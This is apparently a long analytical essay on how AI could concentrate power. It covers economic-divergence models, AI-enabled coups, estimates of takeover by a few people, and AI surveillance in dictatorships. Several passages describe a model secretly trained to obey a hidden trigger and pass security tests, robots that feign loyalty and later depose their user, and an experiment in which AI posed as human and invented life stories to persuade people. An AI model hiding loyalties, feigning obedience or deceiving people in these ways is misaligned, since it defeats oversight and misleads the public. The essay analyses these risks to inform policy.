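A single company would probably also need an intelligence explosion to outgrow its rivals. Davidson imagines an AI company that acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings and has nine months before competitors match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. To overtake it, the company would have to double its stock every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson expects a doubling to take about a year just after AGI, so the company would need nine years. He later came to think the scenario more plausible, but only because he assumed the company would by then have much better AI from a software explosion, so his original doubts still apply without one.

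### RAND's model of two blocs

A lead might also reinforce itself in less dramatic ways. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, models when the gap between a leading and a following bloc would close and when it would widen. He uses "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

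The model follows three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, *x*, measures how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, *z*, measures how much more AI labour the leader's economy uses. The hardware gap, *h*, covers chips, data centres and the power to run them. All three are logarithms, so zero means equality and every additional 0.7 or so doubles the leader's advantage. Leaving out the head start that the leader gets at the beginning, the gaps change each year as follows:

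- change in *x* = λx × *x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)
- change in *z* = λz × *z* + ρ × *x* − τ × (the amount by which *z* exceeds *h*, if it does)
- change in *h* = λh × *h* + μ × (the gap in income)

Each λ describes how a gap changes on its own. Imitation gradually closes the technology gap if λx is negative, while a positive λx means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. The other parameters describe how the gaps affect each other. β is how much a bloc learns from using AI, ρ is how much better AI increases its use, μ is how much extra income goes into extra hardware, and τ is how much a hardware shortage limits deployment.

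Two loops can widen the gaps even when all three λs are negative. One is the deployment flywheel, in which wider use of AI produces data and experience, these improve the AI, and the better AI finds wider use. If hardware is plentiful, the flywheel outruns imitation when

β × ρ > λx × λz

The other loop runs through investment. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, uses the hardware to run more AI, learns from doing so and earns still more. If hardware is scarce and investment adjusts quickly, this loop wins when

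β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

If the leader's growth reinforces itself faster than rivals can catch up by imitation, a chip shortage protects the leader rather than holding it back, because the richer bloc can pay to overcome the shortage sooner. Slow capital markets delay the widening of the income gap but can't stop it.

Sytsma gives parameter values for four illustrative cases. Putting them into the two conditions yields the following:

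| Case | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625, gap closes | 0.0005 < 0.06, gap closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, gap widens | 0.01 < 0.015, gap closes |
| Deployment flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, gap widens | 0.09 > 0.02, gap widens |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 > −0.01, gap widens | 0.015 > 0.005, gap widens |

The "stable gap" depends on hardware being scarce. If the leader could get all the chips it wanted, the gap would widen under the same parameter values. Even with scarce hardware, the slowest-closing part of the gap would take about 30 years to halve, so the follower would remain behind for a generation.

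In the flywheel case, imitation alone would shrink every gap by about a fifth a year, but β and ρ are strong enough to outweigh it. Sytsma sets both at 0.9. Nobody has measured either of them for AGI, so he varies them from 0 to 1 in his simulations. With both at 0.9 and plentiful hardware, the logarithmic gaps would double about once a year, which is hardly gradual, even though AI does no AI research in this case. With scarce hardware, they would take four or five years to double.

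### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the uncertain parameters at random from wide ranges. In about 21% of them, the blocs converged. In another 28%, the gap was self-widening but grew slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. At that point, a leader investing a tenth of its income in hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income.

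Self-reinforcing AI progress (a positive λx) was present in 1,942 of those 2,024 runs. Of the other 82, the investment loop drove 80 and the flywheel alone drove two. The flywheel rarely drives a run alone because growing deployment soon uses up the spare hardware, and investment then has to keep the process going.

These figures are shares of the parameter values that Sytsma sampled, so they don't measure how probable each route is. He drew λx evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which made five eighths of the range positive, so it is fairer to compare rates within each group. About 78% of the roughly 2,500 runs that should have had a positive λx reached the hundredfold gap, compared with 5% to 6% of the 1,500 or so with a negative λx. In the model, self-reinforcing progress makes extreme dominance much easier, but the real likelihood of the slower route depends on parameter values that nobody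 knows.

The label "intelligence explosion" also includes slow runs, because it applies to any run with a positive λx, however small. In the illustrative case λx is 0.1, so a technology gap would take seven years to double on its own. Runs with a positive λx took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold mark. Some of the 1,942 runs are therefore better examples of slow self-improvement than of the explosion in the standard argument.

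The 82 runs are also not slow by historical standards. To become a hundred times richer than its rival in 20 years, a leader that starts level has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. Economists often use 30% annual growth as a benchmark for explosive growth. Extreme economic dominance within a generation therefore seems to need some kind of explosion, even if it happens in factories and data centres. A milder advantage doesn't need one, but being 30% richer than a rival does not give a country control over it.

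Several simplifications probably exaggerate the divergence. Sytsma does not model trade explicitly, and he keeps the strength of imitation constant however large the gap becomes. He acknowledges that the gap could level off at a large but finite size if followers caught up faster when they were further behind. He also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that its owners keep it under control. When he relaxes the assumption of complete replacement, deployment affects income less for as long as human work remains important, but divergence is still possible.

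Even a hundredfold economic lead would not by itself let a country control its rivals, and Sytsma does not claim that it would. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot dictate to Russia, which could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a leader would have to turn its wealth into a defence against such weapons or some other means of coercion. A large enough lead in technology might well make this possible, but the follower would have strong reason to act before the leader succeeded.

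### Stopping a lead that feeds on itself

Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income reached five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. In "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. He applied each policy to the runs that had reached the hundredfold gap and counted how many no longer reached it by year 20.

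| Policy at medium strength | Averted, with self-reinforcing AI | Averted, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |

Strong denial averted 92.8% of the slower cases but only 11.5% of the explosive ones. This is because denial mostly affects hardware and deployment, which the investment loop cannot run without, whereas AI that improves AI keeps widening the gap by itself. Acting sooner helped in both groups. When the follower imposed strong denial early, it averted about a quarter of the explosive cases.

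The percentages for the slower route come from only about 80 runs. It is also unclear how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could deny that rival anything. It would need to control something the leader could not replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines. Current export controls work in the opposite direction, since the United States leads in AI and restricts China's access to chips. In the model's terms, such controls slow the follower and help preserve the gap.

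### How long a lead in AI lasts

Davidson's argument and Sytsma's model depend heavily on how fast rivals can copy the leader. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that a leader might stay ahead even if AI progress was gradual and spread across many projects. Sytsma cites him in doubting that continuous progress rules out a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo argued that, at times since the Industrial Revolution, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. If AI made progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be worth as much as those 30 years. The leading project would not have to out-invent everyone else combined, because it could use the ideas others published while keeping its own secret. Spies and leaks would still work at human speed. Even with agents inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet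 Union needed four more years to build a bomb.

He later realized that he had made a serious mistake in this argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 30 secret ideas and its rival gains 10 new ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. If faster progress everywhere lets the rival gain 100 ideas a year, the same 30 secrets give the project a lead of less than four months, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead. That will be hard for a project that produces only a small part of the world's new ideas, since most of what speeds it up also speeds up its rivals.

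This correction weakens the case for a single laboratory more than the case for a major power, which might produce a large share of the new ideas itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a fairly short lead could be decisive during fast progress. The correction also applies to Davidson's equation, where the follower stays exactly eight years and four months behind because neither economy learns from the other. If ideas spread between them, the delay would shrink.

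Recent estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones disagree. In July, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen to 6% in June, from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. By late November, however, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

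The widest gap appears in Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an 8 December article on rankings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. American companies held all top ten places. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been four points in January. Part of the change came from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks. But Huxiu also reports that the best American score rose by seven points in little more than a month, and the best Chinese score by one.

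The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares open models, whose weights anyone can download and which include the leading Chinese models, with the best closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so an index that adds private questions may reveal a gap that already existed. Over the first months of 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at four months.

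None of these figures comes close to the lead of several years in Davidson's examples. They do suggest that diffusion has limits, and that chips are one of them. A rival can copy a training method in weeks, but it still needs data centres to use it. Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American developer has more than 36 times as much computing power as the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, partly makes up for China's shortage of chips. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes increasingly sophisticated uses of it, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. There is dispute over how much of China's progress distillation explains. Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese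 AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. A leader that held back one Chinese company would still face the others. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, compared with three American companies at the frontier.

A leader could make distillation much harder by no longer selling access to its best models, but it would then lose the customers whose payments buy its chips and whose use helps improve its AI. Sytsma draws the strength of imitation and the strength of these feedback loops independently, so in many of his runs a leader earns and learns a lot from AI that rivals can barely copy. A real leader would have to choose how much revenue and learning to give up to make its AI harder to copy.

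## Seizing a state with obedient AI workers and soldiers

To take over its own country, a group needs some people to carry out its orders and the rest to stand aside, but it does not need to outgrow foreign rivals. If AI could replace soldiers and officials, the group would need far fewer willing people, and coups might become possible in countries where almost nobody would join one today.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report for Forethought by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three developments that would raise the risk of a coup: AI systems that are personally loyal to an institution's leader, secret loyalties that developers build into AI, and a small group's exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. Personal loyalty is dangerous wherever an institution uses AI widely, even if the AI arrived slowly. Exclusive access matters most when one group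 has a large lead, which a rapid intelligence explosion would provide.

### Why coups fail

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. He did not do it. Less than three hours after the declaration, the lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon complied before dawn.

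This was an attempt at an executive coup, in which a sitting head of government removes the limits on his power. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson says that military coups are very rare in mature democracies but that executive coups are a more realistic danger there. Most executive coups take years. The leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law bit by bit, so it is hard to say when the coup happened. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades and had become authoritarian by 2020.

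For military coups, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that soldiers badly want to avoid fighting one another, so most back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded. They capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it starts to look true. Some plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. Each commander sees the others keep quiet and concludes that they support it.

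Suppose every officer dislikes the plotters and will join them only if he thinks they have at least a 70% chance of success. As long as the officers expect one another to stay loyal, each puts the chance at perhaps 5%, and the coup fails. If a convincing broadcast raises their estimates to 80%, they all join and the coup succeeds, even though they still dislike the plotters. A tenth of an army can defeat the other nine tenths in this way, provided the majority cannot safely find out what their colleagues think.

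The plotters still have to recruit their tenth without giving themselves away. If each person they approach has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, it has a 60% chance of staying secret after they approach ten people, 8% after 50, and 0.6% after 100. Real plotters choose their recruits carefully, so their odds may be better, but the odds still get worse with every extra person the plan requires.

New rulers also need cooperation after they seize power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power after discontent spread through much of society. Soldiers had families and neighbours and could see that the country was doing badly, and the government couldn't make the country work just by giving orders.

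### AI that is loyal to the leader

Robot soldiers that obeyed only the president would carry out orders regardless of which side was likely to win. Seeing them act might persuade human officers that resistance was hopeless. If Yoon had sent such robots to the National Assembly, they would have cleared the chamber before the vote.

Officials can obstruct a leader too, by working slowly, leaking documents or resigning. Davidson points out that a leader who wants to concentrate power has to keep a broad coalition together, usually by offering an ideology or some other justification for each step. AI officials would need no justification. Stead and Hobbs note in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could remove them, and that company leaders depend on boards and executives. A leader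 who could carry out his wishes through loyal AI would have much less to fear from these people.

A president might not have to hide what he was doing. In Davidson's scenario, tension with China leads the United States to rush AI into its armed forces. The president says that military AI should obviously follow the commander-in-chief, since no one has ever expected a drone to check whether its orders were legal. Critics object that he could use such an army to stage a coup, but he has enough supporters to get his way and has already made an example of people who opposed him. The strategy is obvious enough that he doesn't need brilliant advice from AI.

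Davidson doubts that the president would then use much violence, since he would still want people to see him as legitimate. He might use drones to send protesters home, something human soldiers would have refused to do. He would ignore more and more of the limits on his power and replace officials who objected. Eventually everyone would understand that nobody could stop him. AI surveillance could then help him stay in power.

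American law might not forbid a robot army that obeyed only the president. Davidson thinks the Constitution's framers clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military, but they did not foresee such an army, and he is not confident that the text rules it out. Filan adds that the Supreme Court tends to give more weight to the text of a law than to the intent behind it.

None of this requires rapid progress in AI, and slow progress might even make this kind of takeover easier. Robots take time to build and buy, so if a rapid intelligence explosion happened soon, most armies would probably still be made up of people. After decades of steady improvement, far more soldiers might be machines. Lawmakers would have had those decades to decide whom the machines should obey, but they might also have got used to machines that obeyed the president.

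### AI with a secret loyalty

The head of an AI company has no legal authority over the army, so he could not openly demand its loyalty, but he could try to secretly build loyalty to himself into the AI it uses. His company might train a model to behave normally until it received a particular signal, such as a phrase or a date, and then to follow his orders. Robots running on that model could pass the army's security tests and later take part in a coup.

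Filan asked Davidson why arms manufacturers, which already make an army's weapons, do not stage coups. Davidson answered that the weapons need soldiers to operate them, and the military trains those soldiers to respect the law. Several companies also supply the military, so they would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and the market for the most advanced AI might shrink to one, two or three companies. If a single company's AI ran every weapon, that company would face neither obstacle, unlike any arms manufacturer so far.

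Corporate coups have little precedent. The closest examples Davidson offers are rich American companies in very poor countries, such as the fruit company behind the original "banana republic". He accepts that the idea of a corporate coup is more speculative than that of an executive coup.

Secret loyalties do not require a rapid intelligence explosion either. They require only someone at a company that sells AI to the army who has the skill to tamper with it. But slow progress creates problems for a secret loyalty that a president who openly demanded loyalty would not face. The secret would have to be kept for longer, and if auditors, rivals or unhappy employees have a 5% chance of discovering it in any year, they have a 64% chance of doing so within 20 years. The company would also release many new models in that time, and the loyalty would have to survive in each of them. A secretly loyal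 model that helped train its successors might pass the loyalty on, but that would give people more chances to notice it.

### Exclusive access and the power of companies

Davidson is much less sure that exclusive access would be enough by itself. A group with better AI than anyone else would most obviously use it to get AI systems with the right loyalties into the army and the government. It could ask its AI how to hide those loyalties, or how to win the political argument for having them openly. The group might also bypass existing institutions by setting up automated factories, perhaps disguised as a military research project, and quickly building weapons that could defeat the regular army. Davidson calls the claims behind that plan "sci-fi-esque", and they depend on superintelligence.

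*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra 2026) explains how a company might get that far ahead. Cotra expects people to need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. For example, companies will use AI to find and fix software flaws that other AI can exploit, and auditors will use it to catch AI-assisted fraud. This works as long as the defenders' AI is about as good as the attackers'. When Cotra wrote in June, the leading companies had been within a few months of one another for a couple of years. An intelligence explosion could turn those few months into an enormous difference in ability. Only the leading company's AI could then protect people from that same AI. The police and the army would have to depend on it, whoever it was loyal to. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the American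 military.

Both of Cotra's scenarios rely on a fast takeoff. Without one, a lead of a few months stays small, the army can buy AI from someone else, and the government has time to notice a private weapons programme. A company also couldn't get its way through size alone, since no company today earns as much as 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. So on the slower route, a company would probably have to rely on secret loyalties.

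A government can get exclusive access to the best AI without winning a race. Stead and Hobbs distinguish between gaps in access that open gradually, those that an intelligence explosion opens rapidly, and those that appear at once because someone hacks AI systems, gives them particular loyalties or seizes control of them by law or force. Suppose a government let the public use today's best models but reserved every later one for itself. If Epoch AI's index kept rising by 14 points a year, the government's models would be 70 points ahead of the public's after five years. To maintain that lead, the government would also have to block foreign and downloadable models, which would be difficult while open models were only months behind.

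### How much of the army AI would have to replace

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe two paths to a coup. Plotters could use military AI to seize power directly, or they could use AI to help them stage a conventional coup or gradually dismantle a democracy.

The direct path requires weapons that can act without human operators. A leader who uses remotely piloted drones still depends on pilots, who can refuse to fire. But the army would not have to be fully automated. Davidson thinks 10% of the AI systems being secretly loyal to the plotters might be enough if the other 90% did nothing whenever it was unclear who was legally in charge. The 10% figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, though it fits Singh's account of how small forces win.

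The robots' location probably matters as much as their number. A thousand robots guarding the capital could be more useful to plotters than ten thousand on a distant border. The robots would also need power, repairs and working communications. If people provided these, they could stop the robots by withholding them, but perhaps not before the coup was over, since a coup can succeed in a day. An army automated enough to seize a government might therefore still depend on people to hold the country, and the plotters would have to win those people over or replace them too.

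On the conventional path, the army might not have to automate. Human soldiers would only have to stay in their barracks while the leader dismantled the courts and the legislature, with AI helping him with persuasion, planning and staffing. Elections might continue, as in the scenario that opens Qureshi's interview with Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, where people keep voting while a handful of oligarchs make the decisions that matter.

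Davidson's evidence that AI can persuade people came partly from an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers had AI models post comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The AI looked into each person's background and tailored its arguments, sometimes inventing a moving life story. As Davidson remembered it, the AI's comments ranked near the top percentile for persuasiveness, but people who have asked to hear the other side may be unusually easy to persuade. The forum's rules banned AI from posing as human, and Filan understood that the researchers would not publish the study.

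Davidson expected skill at political strategy to come later. Developers can check automatically whether a piece of code works, but it can take years to find out whether a political manoeuvre worked, and the result also depends on many other things.

A president gains less from AI advice if the opposition has equally good advice. So without a large lead in AI, persuasion and planning would probably matter less for seizing power than replacing government staff. Only the government can replace civil servants with AI that does whatever the president wants, and the opposition cannot offset this by using the same model.

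### How likely a takeover by a few people is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) is the most recent attempt to estimate how likely these routes are. It gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. For someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that both assumptions hold, these scenarios would add about 14 percentage points to the overall probability of that outcome.

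Routes involving heads of government make up more than half of the 23%. The two most likely routes are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI, and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders total only about 8%, mainly because a government can notice and stop one of its own companies that is growing too strong. That obstacle disappears if the company and the head of government work together, with the company supplying the AI and the head of government supplying the legal authority to use it.

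nonplus arrived at these figures by combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges for them. They are useful mainly for comparing the routes. Breaking a forecast into parts can expose inconsistencies, but it can't make up for the lack of cases to learn from.

The 23% forecast covers this whole century and allows for both a sudden intelligence explosion within a few years and slow progress over seventy, so it does not estimate the chance without a rapid explosion. Slow progress would presumably make an autocracy less likely to overtake the democracies and then subdue them. It might have less effect on the chance that a head of government takes over his own country.

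Controlling one country also falls far short of controlling humanity's future. A president who took over the United States with loyal robots would still face other nuclear powers. If ten countries each fell to a ruler and two associates, 30 people would hold power over much of the world. That is too many people to count towards the 23%, but ordinary citizens would hardly notice the difference between their rule and that of a smaller group. Estimates of how likely a few people are to control the whole future therefore leave out some outcomes that slow progress makes most plausible.

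### What could stop such a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies. This would help against secret loyalties, but how much depends on what the other companies' AI would do in a crisis. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's robots, one disloyal company would control more than three times the 10% that Davidson thinks might be enough to seize power, so the army would be safe only if the other robots resisted. The suppliers might also be less independent than they look. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's computing power for AI, so models from different developers may run in the same company's data centres.

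Having several AI suppliers does not stop a president who is entitled to command all of them. It could help him, because he could replace a company that refused his terms. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot". A supplier's refusal can draw public attention to what a government wants to do, but the government can still go to a competitor.

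Armies are slow to adopt new equipment. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was not ready for combat until 2015. If superintelligence arrived within a few years, delays like that might mean armies were still made up of humans when it did. They offer little protection if AI develops over decades. War can also shorten these delays. Within three years of Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine was making more than a million drones a year, though people still piloted most of them.

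*Courts.* South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months after he declared martial law. The court had no troops, so its ruling worked because officials, police and soldiers accepted it. If the president's AI did their jobs, a similar ruling might have no effect. Courts could do more by ruling early, while people still staffed the army, on whether a president may lawfully field machines that obey only him. Without a rapid intelligence explosion they would have time, but someone would have to bring a case, and the judges might find that the law allowed it.

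*AI that obeys the law.* Cotra wants governments to make developers build models that answer to the law, not to the firm that made them. Companies would also need internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do something different, and an outside body would have to check that they complied. She would also make companies sell any model they use internally, so that no company could keep a powerful system to itself. She is wary of trying to keep several companies evenly matched, because a tighter race would leave each less time to make its AI safe.

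A law-abiding robot would refuse to drag lawmakers out of parliament. That would restore the check that human soldiers provide, and might make it more dependable, since nobody could frighten or bribe the robot. But refusal may not be enough. In Davidson's example, 10% of the systems can win because the other 90% do nothing. To stop a coup, law-abiding robots would have to act against the plotters, which means deciding for themselves who the lawful government is and using force on its behalf. Many people would find that alarming even if the robots were usually right. It might be safer to have the robots obey a court or several officials acting together, although a patient leader could try to gain control of those as well.

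Gradual executive coups pose a harder problem because the leader changes the law as he goes. An AI that obeyed every valid statute would also obey statutes passed by a legislature he had packed with loyalists. It might resist if its makers had trained it to protect constitutional principles that a legislature cannot override, but people disagree about what those principles require, and the government might insist on its own interpretation. One reader, Linch, replied to Cotra that a company overpowering the state is much less likely than the state partly or fully nationalising AI companies, which could give the executive branch a great deal of control over AI's values. Requiring AI to obey the law therefore protects better against a company or a sudden coup than against a government that can write both the law and the AI's instructions.

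### Human rulers and AI rulers

Solving the alignment problem would not prevent a coup of this kind. A president who wants robots to obey him needs them to be aligned with him, and would be foolish to arm them if he knew they were not. Davidson thinks coups by people using AI may be the second most important danger from AI, after takeover by AI itself. He thinks extra work on preventing these coups would do more good than extra work on preventing AI takeover, because so few people are doing it. He also ranks such coups above terrorist attacks using bioweapons made with AI's help, though he said he had not thought about that comparison in depth.

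Some people doubt that the distinction between human and AI takeovers matters, and Hadshar lists two complaints about it in *New 80k problem profile*. The first is that most takeovers would involve both people and AI seeking power, so it would be hard to tell at the time which kind was happening. The second is that most of the value of the future would be lost whichever of them ended up in charge.

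Rule by a human dictator has some advantages over rule by a misaligned AI. A dictator would probably want at least some people to live well, and he might change his mind or die, whereas a misaligned AI might have no use for people at all. But some dictators enjoy cruelty, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to practise. Human rule therefore looks better if the main fear is extinction, but less clearly so if it is deliberate and lasting oppression.

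Testing whether AI follows its operator's instructions helps prevent an AI takeover, but it would not reveal that the operator was planning a coup. Limiting what any one person can order an AI to do would help prevent a coup, and might also make it harder for a misaligned AI to take control by manipulating one powerful person.

A human coup could lead to rule by AI. Davidson considers a president fooled by robots that pretend to be loyal. He carries out his coup, and the robots later remove him. By then he would have replaced the soldiers and officials who might have stopped the robots.

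## Making an existing dictatorship permanent

A dictator who already commands the army and the police only has to keep power, not seize it. AI might help him keep it even if the technology improves slowly and other countries lead in developing it. Whether this could make his regime permanent depends on what would otherwise bring it down.

### How dictatorships end

The economist Bryan Caplan discusses permanent dictatorship in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He quotes a list from George Orwell's novel *1984* of four ways rulers fall: foreigners conquer them, they govern so badly that the people revolt, a strong and discontented middle group forms, or they lose the will to rule.

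Caplan is mainly concerned with totalitarian regimes, which try to remake how people think and live. Merely authoritarian governments have been quite durable, but the main totalitarian ones fell or softened within decades. Nazi rule ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union and China changed course after new leaders took over. Hardship does not explain these changes, because Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions.

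Dictators have some well-known weaknesses. They seldom hear the truth, depend on guards who could turn on them, have to buy the support of powerful people, and eventually die. They also face popular revolt, and the evidence on AI's effects is strongest for this weakness.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI helps the Chinese government keep control and whether the government's purchases in turn improve AI. It used news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, and records of 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

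When unrest in a prefecture (an area below the level of a province) rose by one standard deviation, local police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both increases, so the researchers also looked only at unrest that the weather helped to predict. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but should not otherwise affect what the police buy. With this method, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

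Police bought more facial recognition where there was unrest, so comparing places with more and less of it would not show whether it reduced unrest. The researchers therefore tested whether weather that normally favours unrest had less effect where police already owned more facial recognition. Where police had one standard deviation more of it, the weather's effect was about a quarter smaller. Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by more than half. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference.

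The estimate of a quarter is uncertain, and in two of the four versions of the analysis it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The result for cameras is also puzzling, because in average weather the places with more of both technologies had more unrest. And a few months with less unrest does not show that a regime will last longer. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

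The suppliers gained too. Two years after its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many of these products were for commercial customers. Such companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another kind of public body.

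80,000 Hours expects power concentrated through AI to reinforce itself, and *AI-tocracy* comes closest to measuring how this happens. Unrest leads police to buy AI, the AI dampens unrest, and the sales help companies make better products for the police to buy. This loop runs over years and does not need AI to do AI research. It may also slow down, since police who no longer faced unrest would have less reason to buy more.

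### What language models add

Those data end before language models became widely available. Cameras can show who attended a protest, but until recently people had to do most of the interpreting of what suspects wrote. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the money and labour needed for authoritarian practices, but does not create them. It also describes how governments use surveillance data for predictive policing, which lets them act against people before they do anything.

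Prediction produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are organising a protest. A system that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would give the police about 10,000 names, fewer than 1% of them organisers. Officers could not quietly investigate so many people. A language model could read all their messages and shorten the list, and a government willing to punish innocent people could tolerate the remaining mistakes.

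*The party’s AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how widely China now uses such systems. AI does much of the online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller companies, so the legal duty to censor has created a market that makes censoring cheaper. The government is pushing courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences. It is also paying for models that can monitor communication in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because commercial developers have little reason to serve such small markets.

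This system still needs human censors. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies wanted them for their cultural and political judgment. They expect better AI to reduce that need, and AGI would presumably remove it. Their evidence also includes procurement documents, company filings and tests of how Chinese models handle 200 sensitive images. It shows what the state and its suppliers are building, but not how much these tools reduce resistance.

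Other governments are doing similar things. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes Russia's Oculus system, which detects banned material online and helps the authorities monitor the people who share it. It also reports that OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. In draft sales material, the users claimed that the tool's findings could go to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests abroad. That claim may be exaggerated. A ban would not stop a serious buyer, who could download an open model instead.

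Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought the real danger to the regime came from hidden sceptics inside the party. He may be right about regimes willing to use terror on that scale. Ordinary dictatorships are more vulnerable to mass protests, like those that drove out Tunisia's president in 2011, so surveillance could prolong their rule more.

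### Hearing the truth

People who bring a dictator bad news risk looking disloyal, so they flatter him instead. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) calls this problem the "dictator's dilemma", a term from the economist Ronald Wintrobe. The ruler may be unable to get the truth even if he wants it, and the flattery does not show that his advisers are loyal.

Today's AI can help dictators get around some of the people who flatter them. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, while a famine killed about 30 million people. Software can now estimate a harvest from satellite images, without relying on officials' reports. Language models can also summarise millions of online posts, and *The Dictator Dilemma* cites research on rulers who use AI and control of the internet to learn what their people think.

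But surveillance also makes the information it collects less reliable. People who know that the police read their messages stop writing what they think, so a model's analysis of those messages could show contentment just before a revolt. Censorship makes this worse. Ryan and colleagues describe a Chinese national standard under which developers of generative AI services are to exclude any source of training data if more than 5% of it is "illegal or undesirable". A model trained on what remained would be poor at recognising the complaints a ruler most needs to know about. The government could train an uncensored model for its own use, but officials would still choose which of its findings to pass on to the ruler.

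AGI could do more to keep a dictator informed, because it could audit ministries and question officials without having a career to protect. The dictator would still have to believe the results. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A dictator who retrained his AI whenever it displeased him would eventually train it to tell him what he wanted to hear.

### Guards and paid supporters

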